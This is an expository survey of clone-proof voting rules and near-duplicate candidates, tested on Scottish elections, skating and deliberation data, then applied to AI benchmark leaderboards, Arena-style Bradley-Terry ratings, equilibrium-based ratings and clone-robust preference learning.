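The first set comes from 1,070 Scottish local elections with 3 to 14 candidates. None had exact clones, even though parties often nominate several candidates for the same council ward. On average, the closest pair in an election had an α of 0.24 and a β of 0.44. For candidates from different parties, the closest pair had an average α of 0.45 and an average β of 0.9. Of the nearly 700 pairs with an α of at most 0.2, 99.4% belonged to the same party.

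Party loyalty is far from complete, though. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025), which uses the same 1,070 elections, describes one in which 1,624 voters ranked both Labour candidates above everyone else, while many more put a Labour candidate first.

The second set covers 48 figure skating contests, each with 7 to 9 judges and 14 to 30 skaters. Exact clones appeared in 22 of the contests. The judges often agreed closely, which makes β the better measure. If all the judges submit the same ranking, nobody ranks the first and third skaters next to each other, so α is 1, even though only one skater is ranked between them.

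The third set has 2,581 small deliberations. In each one, five people ranked four statements on a topic such as climate change. The data come from the project behind *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which trained a language model to draft statements that a group could agree on. The statements in each deliberation drew on the same personal opinions and were often very similar. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the profiles, compared with 17.3% of randomly generated profiles of the same size.

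The table shows how often each rule met each condition. Approximate clones here are pairs with α above 0 and at most 0.2. The last column gives the share of elections in which no single loser's withdrawal would change the winner.

| Data | Rule | Exact clones | Approximate clones, full condition | Approximate clones, weak condition | All pairs, full condition | No loser matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
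| Scottish elections | Ranked pairs | – | 94% | 100% | 78% | 98% |
| | Instant-runoff | – | 94% | 100% | 76% | 93% |
| | Borda | – | 84% | 92% | 72% | 84% |
| | Plurality | – | 84% | 87% | 66% | 68% |
| Skating | Ranked pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| | Instant-runoff | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| | Borda | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| | Plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 96% |
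| Deliberations | Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 96% | 62% | 95% |
| | Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% | 96% | 62% | 90% |
| | Borda | 91% | 71% | 93% | 54% | 78% |
| | Plurality | 91% | 73% | 92% | 48% | 74% |

In the Scottish elections, the two clone-proof rules failed the full condition for 6% of approximate clones, compared with 16% for Borda and plurality. Losers rarely affected the result under ranked pairs, so most of its failures are probably like the one in Alaska, where the winner withdraws and the other member of the pair does not win instead.

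The clone-proof rules failed more often in the deliberations. With only five voters, an α of 0.2 means that one person separates the pair, and a single ballot can easily decide the result. The skating contests usually had a clear winner, and all four rules did well.

Delemazure doubts that the weak condition is strict enough to be useful, since every rule met it for at least 90% of all pairs in every dataset. In the deliberations, instant-runoff voting failed it less often for pairs that nobody ranked together (3%) than for pairs with an α of 0.4 (5%). When nobody ranks two statements together, one is usually a clear loser that can be dropped safely.

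The condition is more informative for similar candidates. In Scotland, plurality failed it for 13% of pairs that were approximate clones, compared with 4% of all pairs, so it failed more often where vote splitting is most likely. Ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting almost never failed it for approximate clones.

These results are a good reason to prefer ranked pairs to plurality or Borda, but they don't show that it is better than other Condorcet methods. Delemazure tested no Condorcet method that lacks clone-proofness. Nearly all the Scottish elections had a Condorcet winner, so minimax, Copeland and Kemeny would usually have elected the same candidate as ranked pairs.

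The Scottish data also have limits. Each election filled several seats, so voters were not choosing a single winner. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) reports that voters very often ranked only some of the candidates. Delemazure kept only the complete rankings, which reduced the electorates from 664–14,217 voters to 43–2,905. Voters who rank every candidate may not be typical.

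Borda does better when the test covers the whole ranking. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) used the Scottish elections to measure how much the order of the remaining candidates changes when one is removed. Borda was usually the most stable of five rules, ahead of plurality, two versions of approval scoring and the single transferable vote. In one ward in Renfrewshire, removing a candidate reversed the order of 7% of the remaining pairs of candidates on average under Borda and 27% under the single transferable vote, although both rules ranked the same candidate first.

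Sana and colleagues did not test a Condorcet method either. In the Renfrewshire ward, the Borda ranking agreed with every head-to-head majority, so ranked pairs would have produced the same ranking, and removing a candidate would not have reversed the order of any remaining pair.

### Finding approximate clones

Measuring α for a single pair is easy, but searching for larger groups can be hard. In *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) look for groups of candidates that a given number of voters rank consecutively. Any such group must appear consecutively on at least one ballot, so a program can list the consecutive groups on each ballot and count how many voters share each one. This takes seconds with a few hundred voters and candidates. Such a group may reflect voters' ignorance instead of similarity between the candidates. For instance, people outside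 Europe may rank all the cheeses they have never tasted next to each other.

*Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) also considers groups that every voter ranks close together, with at most q outsiders in between. Such a group need not be an unbroken run on any ballot, and deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete. The paper's algorithm is still practical when q is small. It starts from a stretch of one ballot and looks for a voter who spreads the remaining candidates too widely. Of those candidates, at least one of the two that this voter ranks highest and lowest cannot belong to the group, so the algorithm tries removing each in turn. Dividing all the candidates into groups is easy if no group has more than two members, but NP-complete if groups can have three.

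On approval ballots, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, exact clones have the same supporters. In *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two candidates by the number of voters who approve only one of them. A city that lets residents vote on how to spend its budget could use this to check whether an organised group had won funding for several similar projects. The measure can mislead when there are many projects, because two unpopular ones may be a small distance apart even if no voter approves both. Comparing only projects with similar numbers of approvals reduces the problem.

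*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) treats alternatives with similar features as approximate clones, so nearness does not have to come from ballots.

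## Leaderboards where benchmarks rank the models

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks used to score AI models. A leaderboard usually combines the results of several benchmarks into one ranking. This works like an election in which each benchmark is a voter that ranks the models by score.

Near-duplicates are easier to enter on a leaderboard than in a political election. Berker and colleagues point out that a developer can submit a second version of a language model after slightly different fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. Leaderboards for AI agents leave even more room for variants. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) explains that each row stands for a whole configuration of model, prompts, tools and budget. One model can therefore fill several rows.

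### How a weaker version lifts a stronger one

Suppose model A scores higher than model B on three benchmarks, and B scores higher on two. B's developer then enters B′, a slightly weaker version that comes just below B everywhere:

| Benchmarks | Without B′ | With B′ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B | A, B, B′ |
| 2 | B, A | B, B′, A |

Three common ways of combining the rankings now put B first:

| | A | B | B′ |
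|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points without B′ | 3 | 2 | – |
| Borda points with B′ | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Average rank without B′ | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Average rank with B′ | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Mean win rate without B′ | 60% | 40% | – |
| Mean win rate with B′ | 60% | 70% | 20% |

As in the earlier Borda example, adding B′ gives B an extra point on every benchmark but gives A one on only three. A Condorcet method keeps A first because A beats both B and B′ on three of the five benchmarks.

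This effect can be unintentional. If a developer's old models stay on the leaderboard, they can raise the ranking of its newest one in the same way.

Real leaderboards use these rules. *MMTEB* (2025), which tests models that turn text into lists of numbers, treats each task as a voter and ranks the models by Borda count. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model outscores, averaged over the benchmarks. It always gives the same order as Borda when no scores tie, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

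Their own study concerns a different manipulation, training a model on the test data. They held the competing models fixed and counted how many benchmarks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under pairwise majority. Mean win rate therefore gave the best protection against this kind of cheating, although it is easy to manipulate with copies. In the five-benchmark example, B's developer would have to train on one benchmark to overtake A, but could get the same result by entering B′ instead.

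### Voting-as-Evaluation

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, proposed using voting rules to evaluate AI agents, an approach they call Voting-as-Evaluation. Its main attraction is that tasks do not need a common scale, because only the order of the agents within each task counts. They compared nine rules and listed three main properties:

| Property | Meaning | Rules listed as having it |
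|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | An agent that beats every other head to head comes first | Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries |
| Clone consistency | Near-duplicates do not change the ranking | Ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries |
| Population consistency | If two sets of tasks agree on a winner, so does the combined set | Approval, Borda, plurality, maximal lotteries |

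Approval voting here gives a point to each of the top few agents on a task. The ninth rule, the single transferable vote, has none of the three properties in the paper's table. It is clone-proof when it elects one winner, but the paper uses it to elect several.

The formal definition of clone consistency is narrower than its description. It consists of Tideman's two conditions, which apply only to who wins and only when the clones are exact.

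Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because only that rule has all three properties. To get a full ranking, they put every agent with a positive probability of winning on the top level, remove those agents, and repeat with the rest to fill each level below.

This repetition can separate clones. In the 12-voter cycle where nine voters prefer a2 to a1, the maximal lottery gives a2, b and c positive probabilities and a1 none. Repeating the lottery therefore puts a1 alone on the second level, below b, although 8 of the 12 voters prefer a1 to b. Without a2, a1 would share the top level. The method protects the winner against clones, but its lower levels need to be read with more caution.

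They first applied the nine rules to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. Seven of the agents were versions of one learning algorithm, DQN, and the eighth, A3C, worked on a different principle. All nine rules ranked Rainbow, a DQN variant, first because it beat every other agent head to head.

The voting rule affected only A3C's position relative to the others. A3C came second under plurality, third under the single transferable vote, and fourth or fifth under the other rules. It had 12 first places, while the seven DQN variants split the remaining 42. This looks like mild vote splitting, although the variants were not clones.

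They also ranked 25 language models on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks such as using a database or shopping on the web. GPT-4 beat every other model head to head and came first under all the rules. Repeated maximal lotteries sorted the models into 17 levels, with a single model on each of the top six. Text-davinci-002, in sixth place, had almost the same overall score as text-bison-001 but did better on more tasks and finished one level higher.

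A third application tested predictions instead of just comparing rankings. It treated each of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, as a voter ranking the human players. Copeland predicted the order of finish in new games best, and significantly better than Elo, the chess rating system. Borda did worse than Elo. The test included no clone-proof rule, so its results support head-to-head comparison in general but not clone-proofness.

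### A test with cloned agents

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested clones directly in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. In their set-up, a ranking method starts with no data. In each round it receives noisy scores for two agents on one task and updates its ranking. They simulated eight agents and 50 tasks, with each task's ranking a random variation on a known true order.

They then added eight clones of randomly chosen agents. A coin toss placed each clone directly above or below its original, on the same side for every task. The methods ranked all 16 agents, but the error was measured only on the original eight.

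The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds, as a percentage of the largest possible error. For the full order, the error is the share of pairs in the wrong order. For the top three, it reflects both which agents were chosen and how they were ordered.

| Method | Full order, no clones | Full order, with clones | Top three, no clones | Top three, with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
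| Elo | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Copeland | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Nash averaging | 8.8 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 17.8 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings that contradict as few comparisons as possible. Nash averaging rates agents by their expected scores in a game against an opponent who chooses the tasks.

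Clone-proofness did not help here. The error of ranked pairs on the full order roughly doubled, while the error of Elo, which is not clone-proof, rose by only about half. Ranked pairs did about as well as Copeland, which is not clone-proof either.

This is consistent with the theorems, which compare results when the votes are fully known. The methods in this test were still collecting data, and adding clones left less data for each pair. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but 16 agents form 120. If a method picks pairs at random, 10,000 rounds give each pair about 357 comparisons without clones and only 83 with them. Ranked pairs and Copeland depend on the result for each pair, so the shortage affects them more than it affects an average score, which pools all of an agent's results.

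Another version of ranked pairs supports this explanation. It estimates each agent's average score on each task before ranking the agents and counting the votes. With clones, its error on the full order was 1.0%, close to Elo's 0.9%. The corresponding version of Copeland also had an error of 1.0%, so the improvement came from better use of the data, not clone-proofness.

The test did not include a run with eight extra agents that were *not* clones, so it cannot show how much of the added error came from copying. It also left out Borda, the rule most clearly at risk. The simulated tasks probably produced few majority cycles. In a separate check with the same spread of rankings, Kemeny's rule recovered the true order in all 1,000 trials. Without cycles, Condorcet methods agree once they have enough data, whether or not they are clone-proof.

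### When averaging scores is enough

The average score did best on the simulated data. When a leaderboard averages raw scores, each model's result depends only on its own performance, so no new entrant, including a clone, can change the order of the others. Clones are a problem for methods that compare models with one another, such as average ranks and win rates.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often new entrants matter on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing order. These are averages over 50 runs:

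| Rule | GLUE, 28 additions | SuperGLUE, 20 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Minimax looks stable partly because it left 21 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with others. The added systems were ordinary ones, not copies, and the framework does not include ranked pairs or Schulze. The results therefore show how sensitive Borda is to new systems in general, but not how much clone-proofness would help.

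*Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on optimisation algorithms, recommends using raw data for this reason. It also notes that ranks treat every gap between neighbours as equal, however much their scores differ.

However, raw scores need a common scale. In the Atari data, every agent scored below −10,000 on a skiing game, far outside the range of the other games. A few such games could dominate a raw average.

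Rescaling can solve this, but it may again let other models affect the result. One method scores the weakest model on each benchmark 0 and the strongest 100. Adding a close copy of a model hardly changes this scale, but adding a very weak model can shrink the gaps between all the others.

AgentBench instead divides each score by the average score on that task, so copies can change the ranking if the organisers recalculate the averages after each entry. Suppose A scores 60 and 20 on two tasks, and B scores 30 and 45. The averages are 45 and 32.5, so B's total is 2.05 and A's is 1.95. Adding an exact copy of B changes the averages to 40 and 36.7. A then leads by 2.05 to 1.98, because the copy reduces the weight of the task on which B is strong. Organisers can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance.

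Averaging did badly when Lanctot and colleagues repeated their experiment without clones on real Atari results, with scores rescaled from the weakest agent to the strongest. It put 26% of pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 1.3% for ranked pairs and 1.1% for Elo. But the true order was unknown, so they used Kemeny's ranking as the standard, which favours methods that count wins more than methods that use the size of score differences.

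### Variants that are not clones

Clone-proofness strictly applies only if no benchmark places another model between the variants, a condition rarely met even within one family. Lanctot and colleagues found that no two of the 54 Atari games ranked the eight agents in the same order, although most were DQN variants.

The published totals show that the seven DQN variants were far from being a clone set. A3C came first in 12 games and second or third in 10 more, which accounts for at most 144 of its 187 Borda points. To earn the rest, it had to finish between fourth and seventh in at least 11 other games. A3C therefore ranked between DQN variants in at least 21 of the 54 games.

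Chance also separates variants of the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, Huang found that 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents were too close to call, using 95% intervals and a minimum difference of two percentage points. In one pair, the agents solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two. When scores are this close, small random differences can easily place another model between two versions of the same one, and this becomes more likely as the number of models grows.

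With only a few benchmarks, even a clone-proof rule gives weaker protection against near-clones, as in the five-person deliberations.

Under a Condorcet method, a Condorcet winner still wins when weaker variants of its rivals are added, even if those variants are not exact clones. In the example, B′ could rank several places below B on some benchmarks and A would still win.

Condorcet winners seem to be common on leaderboards. The Atari data, AgentBench and GLUE each had one. SuperGLUE had none, but only because the human baseline and the ERNIE system tied with each other and lost to no other entry. When a leaderboard has a Condorcet winner, replacing Borda with any Condorcet method brings most of the benefit for first place. Clone-proofness matters more for the lower places, where cycles can arise even if there is a clear winner.

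Copies can overturn a Borda lead only when the benchmarks disagree. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites a more general result by Zhang and Hardt, who used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off between the diversity of a set of benchmarks and the stability of its ranking.

### Duplicated benchmarks

Clone-proofness does not protect against copied benchmarks, because they add voters rather than candidates. In the example, A beats B by three benchmarks to two. If the organisers split one of the benchmarks that favour B into three parts, and each part ranks the models in the same order as the original, B wins by four to three. Every rule that follows the majority between two candidates, including ranked pairs and Schulze, then changes its winner.

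Average scores are also sensitive to near-duplicate benchmarks. If one of five equally weighted benchmarks is split into three parts, and each part gives the same scores as the whole, that benchmark's weight rises from 1/5 to 3/7. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) describes simple averaging as the dominant practice on text-embedding leaderboards and notes that it is sensitive to redundant datasets.

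A ranking method should not ignore every repeated ranking. If 99 benchmarks put A above B and one put B above A, such a method would count only two rankings, and if it treated all benchmarks equally and all models equally, it would have to declare a tie. Two benchmarks may give the same ranking because one copies the other or because they independently support the same conclusion, and the rankings alone do not show which. Some rating methods ignore copied tasks, but Lanctot and colleagues reject this property because it prevents evaluators from giving important tasks more weight.

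Rofin and colleagues offer two remedies, both of which rely on an evaluator's judgement to group related benchmarks. The evaluator can then divide one vote equally among the benchmarks in each group, or hold a separate vote within each group and combine the results. In the example, giving each of the three parts a third of a vote restores A's three-to-two lead.

The choice of remedy for near-duplicate measures can change which model wins. One study compared seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. For each task, it measured efficiency in four closely related ways: power, running time, graphics processor use and estimated carbon emissions. Counting every measure equally favoured two small, fast models, DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT. DistilBERT came first when the groups of related measures were weighted, and ALBERT came first when votes were taken within each group first.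 DeBERTa had the best average performance.

Another approach is to use fewer benchmarks. *Metritocracy* (2025) selects a smaller set that still represents every sufficiently large group of benchmarks that agree in placing a model near the top. This reduces redundancy, but group size still matters, so copies of a benchmark can help its group become large enough to qualify for representation.

Removing benchmarks can also make the ranking less accurate. When Lanctot and colleagues used a version of this method to choose Atari games, cutting the set from 57 games to about 44 raised the average share of pairs in the wrong order from 1.4% to 2.3%.

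## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons of models

Some leaderboards rank models by head-to-head votes instead of fixed benchmarks. The best known, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. No visitor ranks all the models, so the votes do not form a profile, but they show how often each model beats each of the others, which is all that ranked pairs and Schulze need. Arenas instead convert the votes into ratings, and adding a copy of a model can change which model is rated first.

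### How Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings work

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable.

Elo ratings come from chess and use the same curve on a different scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)).

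A 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. The original Elo system updates the ratings after every game by moving points from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the win was unexpected. Recent games therefore count more, and the same games in a different order would produce different ratings. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player who improves, but less for a language model that stays the same. Bradley-Terry uses all the games at once, so their order doesn't matter.

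Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the current code fits Bradley-Terry and then converts the result to Elo's scale, though people often still call the scores Elo ratings. *SciArena* (2025), which compares models' answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same method.

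According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has since July 2025 given battles less weight the more often they occur, so that new or retired models with few votes are treated fairly. Since May 2026, it has also corrected for two biases in votes from one type of session, including a preference for the answer on the left. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, which opened in June 2026, works differently, using signals such as file downloads and retries.

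The 2025 reweighting brings the calculation closer to one in which every pair of models is compared equally often, but each copy of a model still counts as a separate opponent.

### A copy that changes the leader

Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time, B beats model C 65% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If each model plays each rival once, A wins an average of 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 games, while B and C each average 0.95 wins.

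With equal numbers of games, Bradley-Terry puts the models in the order of their average win rates, a result that Procaccia and colleagues connect to the Borda count. So A rates first. Now add C′, a copy of C that does exactly as well as C against A and B and splits its games with C evenly:

| | Expected wins without C′ | Expected wins with C′ | Points above C without C′ | Points above C with C′ |
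|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.50 | 35 | 9 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0 | 26 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | – | 1.45 | – | 0 |

B now has the highest rating, although neither A nor B has changed. B gains another 0.65 wins from the copy, C′, but A gains only 0.40. This is crowding, because C′ is a copy of neither the old leader nor the new one.

Ranked pairs and Schulze keep A first because A's majority over B and B's majority over C are both larger than C's majority over A, and the copy only repeats two of these majorities.

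This kind of failure can happen without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 68% of the time. A is then the Condorcet winner and rates first, with 1.15 expected wins to B's 1.13. Adding one copy of C puts B ahead, 1.81 to 1.75, although any Condorcet method would still rank A first.

B's developer could not get this result by copying B. In the first example, a copy of B would leave A ahead by 1.80 to 1.45. Entering a slightly weaker version of B would also help less than it does on a benchmark leaderboard, because answer quality varies from prompt to prompt, so B might beat that version only slightly more than half the time. The developer would do better to enter a copy of C, which is possible if C's weights are public.

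### When copies do no harm

Adding a copy cannot change the ratings if the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the copy gets the same strength as its original and the other strengths stay the same, the strengths still predict every win rate correctly, including the even split between the copy and its original. They are therefore still the best fit, and the only one, apart from adding the same number to every strength.

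The win totals lead to the same conclusion. Under Bradley-Terry, if A is stronger than B, A beats every third model more often than B does, so each copy of C adds more to A's total than to B's. Both examples violate Bradley-Terry, because A beats B but beats C less often than B does.

Real votes can depart from the Bradley-Terry model because people want different things. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, but that the strengths assigned to the language models differ from person to person. The combined votes of such people do not generally fit any single Bradley-Terry model. Differences between prompts have a similar effect if one language model is better at code and another at poetry.

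Arena has many entries that could act as near-copies. In July 2026 it added Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort, and it has listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them. Arena may retire an older model from battles when a newer one in the same series arrives. But battles against models that no longer appear on the leaderboard still count toward the ratings, so retiring an old version doesn't remove its effect on other models' ratings.

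The distortion these entries cause in the ratings depends on how far the votes depart from the rating model. In the 2026 simulations with cloned agents, Elo remained more accurate than ranked pairs, so Elo's theoretical weakness need not be large in practice.

### Ratings from equilibria

Another group of methods ignores copies of both models and tasks. These methods treat evaluation as a game and rate each model by how well it does when the players choose strategically.

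The first was Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses a task. The model's score on that task is the first player's gain and the second player's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each model's rating is its average score against the task player's equilibrium strategy. If someone copies a task, the task player can split the original task's probability between the two versions, and no rating changes.

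Nash averaging can also compare models directly, using their margins as payoffs in the same game that defines maximal lotteries. In the three-model example, the equilibrium gives A probability 1/3, B 2/9 and C 4/9, and all three get the same rating. A copy of C shares C's probability and leaves the ratings equal, so the method is safe against the copy, but it doesn't put A first even without the copy.

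The version with tasks has a different drawback. The task player is rewarded for low scores, so the hardest tasks determine the ratings. Suppose model X scores 90 and 20 on two tasks, while Y scores 50 and 25. Both models do worse on the second task, so the task player always chooses it. Y is then rated above X despite having a much lower average.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a three-player game. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task. Each model player receives its own model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The task player receives the size of the difference, so it prefers tasks that separate the models.

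Such a game can have many unconnected equilibria, and adding a copy could lead a method to select a different one. Marris and colleagues therefore use a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Imagine a referee who draws a combination of two models and a task at random and tells each player which part to play. The draw is an equilibrium if no player would gain, on average, by ignoring the referee and always playing one fixed option. The *deviation gain* of an option is the average change in a player's payoff from always playing it. The ratings come from these gains:

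1. Find the way of drawing combinations that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that cannot go any lower.
3. Repeat with the remaining options until every gain is fixed.

Each option's final gain is its rating. Ratings are never above zero, and higher is better. Every step is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly.

A copied option has the same deviation gain as its original. The referee can divide probability between the two, but this creates no new combinations of gains. The procedure uses only the largest gain, which stays the same when a gain is repeated. Average win rates are vulnerable to copies because repeating a value can shift an average.

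Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a benchmark that tests language models on 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. Elo and simple averaging gave nearly identical ratings, but under deviation ratings GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Each had a different strength, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Marris and colleagues see such ties as an advantage, because there is no single best model when each leads at something different.

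However, the ties can hide large differences. With the scores above, deviation ratings tie X and Y, although X leads by 40 points on one task and trails by only 5 on the other. A user who cares equally about both tasks would prefer X. Copying the first task ten times would not break the tie.

### Protection on one side or both

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to argue that voting rules are not enough for arenas. Clone-proof rules ignore copies of models but count every copy of a prompt, because prompts act as votes and ignoring repeated votes would contradict the purpose of an election. Liu and colleagues call this protection one-sided and consider it insufficient for an arena, where anyone can submit the same prompt repeatedly.

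In their game, a prompt player chooses a prompt, and two other players, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king receives between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers its model's answer to the rebel's. The rebel normally receives the opposite amount, but gets −1 if it chooses the same model as the king, so it must look for the best challenger. The prompt player again receives the strength of the judge's preference, whichever answer the judge prefers.

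To choose among the Nash equilibria, the method starts with players who choose almost at random and follows their strategies as the randomness disappears. A uniform start gives more weight to an option that has copies, which are other options that earn the same payoff whatever the other players choose. If one of a player's two distinct options has three extra copies, that option and its copies start with a combined probability of 4/5. Liu and colleagues replace the usual measure of randomness with *affinity entropy*, which accounts for how similar the options are. Each distinct option and its copies then start with a combined probability of 1/2, however many copies there are.

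The method was tested with 17 language models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult arena prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models on every prompt eight times, which required more than half a million judgements. Before any copying, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 added prompts, the model fell far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. When they went back to the usual entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed too. The method has no guarantee for near-copies, but the rankings changed only gradually when they added some. The judge may have favoured its own answers, so the test is better evidence about copied prompts than about which model was best.

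They also simulated developers who keep releasing models to maximise a rating. Under Elo, the models improved mainly in whichever skill the prompts tested most often, while under equilibrium ratings they improved across skills. Copied prompts could therefore influence which models developers build, as well as how existing models rank.

Liu and colleagues are right that voting rules leave this gap, but how often a prompt occurs can be useful information. If most users ask for help with code, a rating meant to predict user satisfaction should give code more weight. Equilibrium ratings depend on which prompts separate the strongest models, regardless of how many people ask them. These ratings suit an evaluator who wants to cover many skills and distrusts the mix of prompts.

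They also need much more data than an arena collects. Each Arena prompt normally gets answers from only two models, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead.

Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes it keeps for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The filter detects repeated text, so it may miss a prompt that someone rewords each time.

### Weighting answers by how distinct they are

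Bradley-Terry is also used in *preference learning*, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to fit a reward function that can score any answer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high rewards. The candidates here are answers, and near-copies are common because language models often produce similar text.

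Procaccia and colleagues call an algorithm *robust to approximate clones* if the change in rewards from adding an answer can be made arbitrarily small by making that answer close enough to an existing one. They assume that people value similar answers similarly and that there are enough comparisons to show the true win rate for every pair. They prove that even with this much data, the standard algorithm, which maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a small penalty for extreme rewards, is not robust. It ranks answers by average win rate, so a near-copy counts as a whole extra opponent, no matter how close it is to the original.

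Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

They illustrate this with a square whose sides have length 1. With answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) changes them as follows:

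| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two similar answers now have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the original answer's 0.375. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the other weights change. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted algorithm is robust to near-duplicates.

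The same idea fixes the three-model example. If C and C′ each count as half an opponent, A again has 1.10 expected wins and B has 0.95.

The experiment used a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. One of the two datasets contained extra near-copies of descriptions. With the standard algorithm, adding these copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted algorithm, each topic's reward was roughly the same in both datasets.

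The judges were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues caution that ordinary answers to this request might not divide so neatly by topic. The experiment shows that near-copies can change the preferences a model learns, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real training.

Weighting requires a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the votes. For text, Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. An arena would need a comparable measure for models, such as whether they share a developer or how similar their answers are. Developers might then try to make their variants look more different than they are. Ranked pairs and Schulze need no such measure, but they guarantee full protection only when the copies have exactly the same margins against every other model.

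### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Developers can also gain from variants that never appear on the leaderboard, by testing several privately and releasing only the one with the highest score. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest is likely to belong to a variant that got lucky votes.

In symbols, suppose N variants have the same true strength and β̂ₖ is the estimate for variant k. Then

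E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

whenever N is at least 2 and the estimates contain some random error.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used Chatbot Arena, using data on 2 million battles and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

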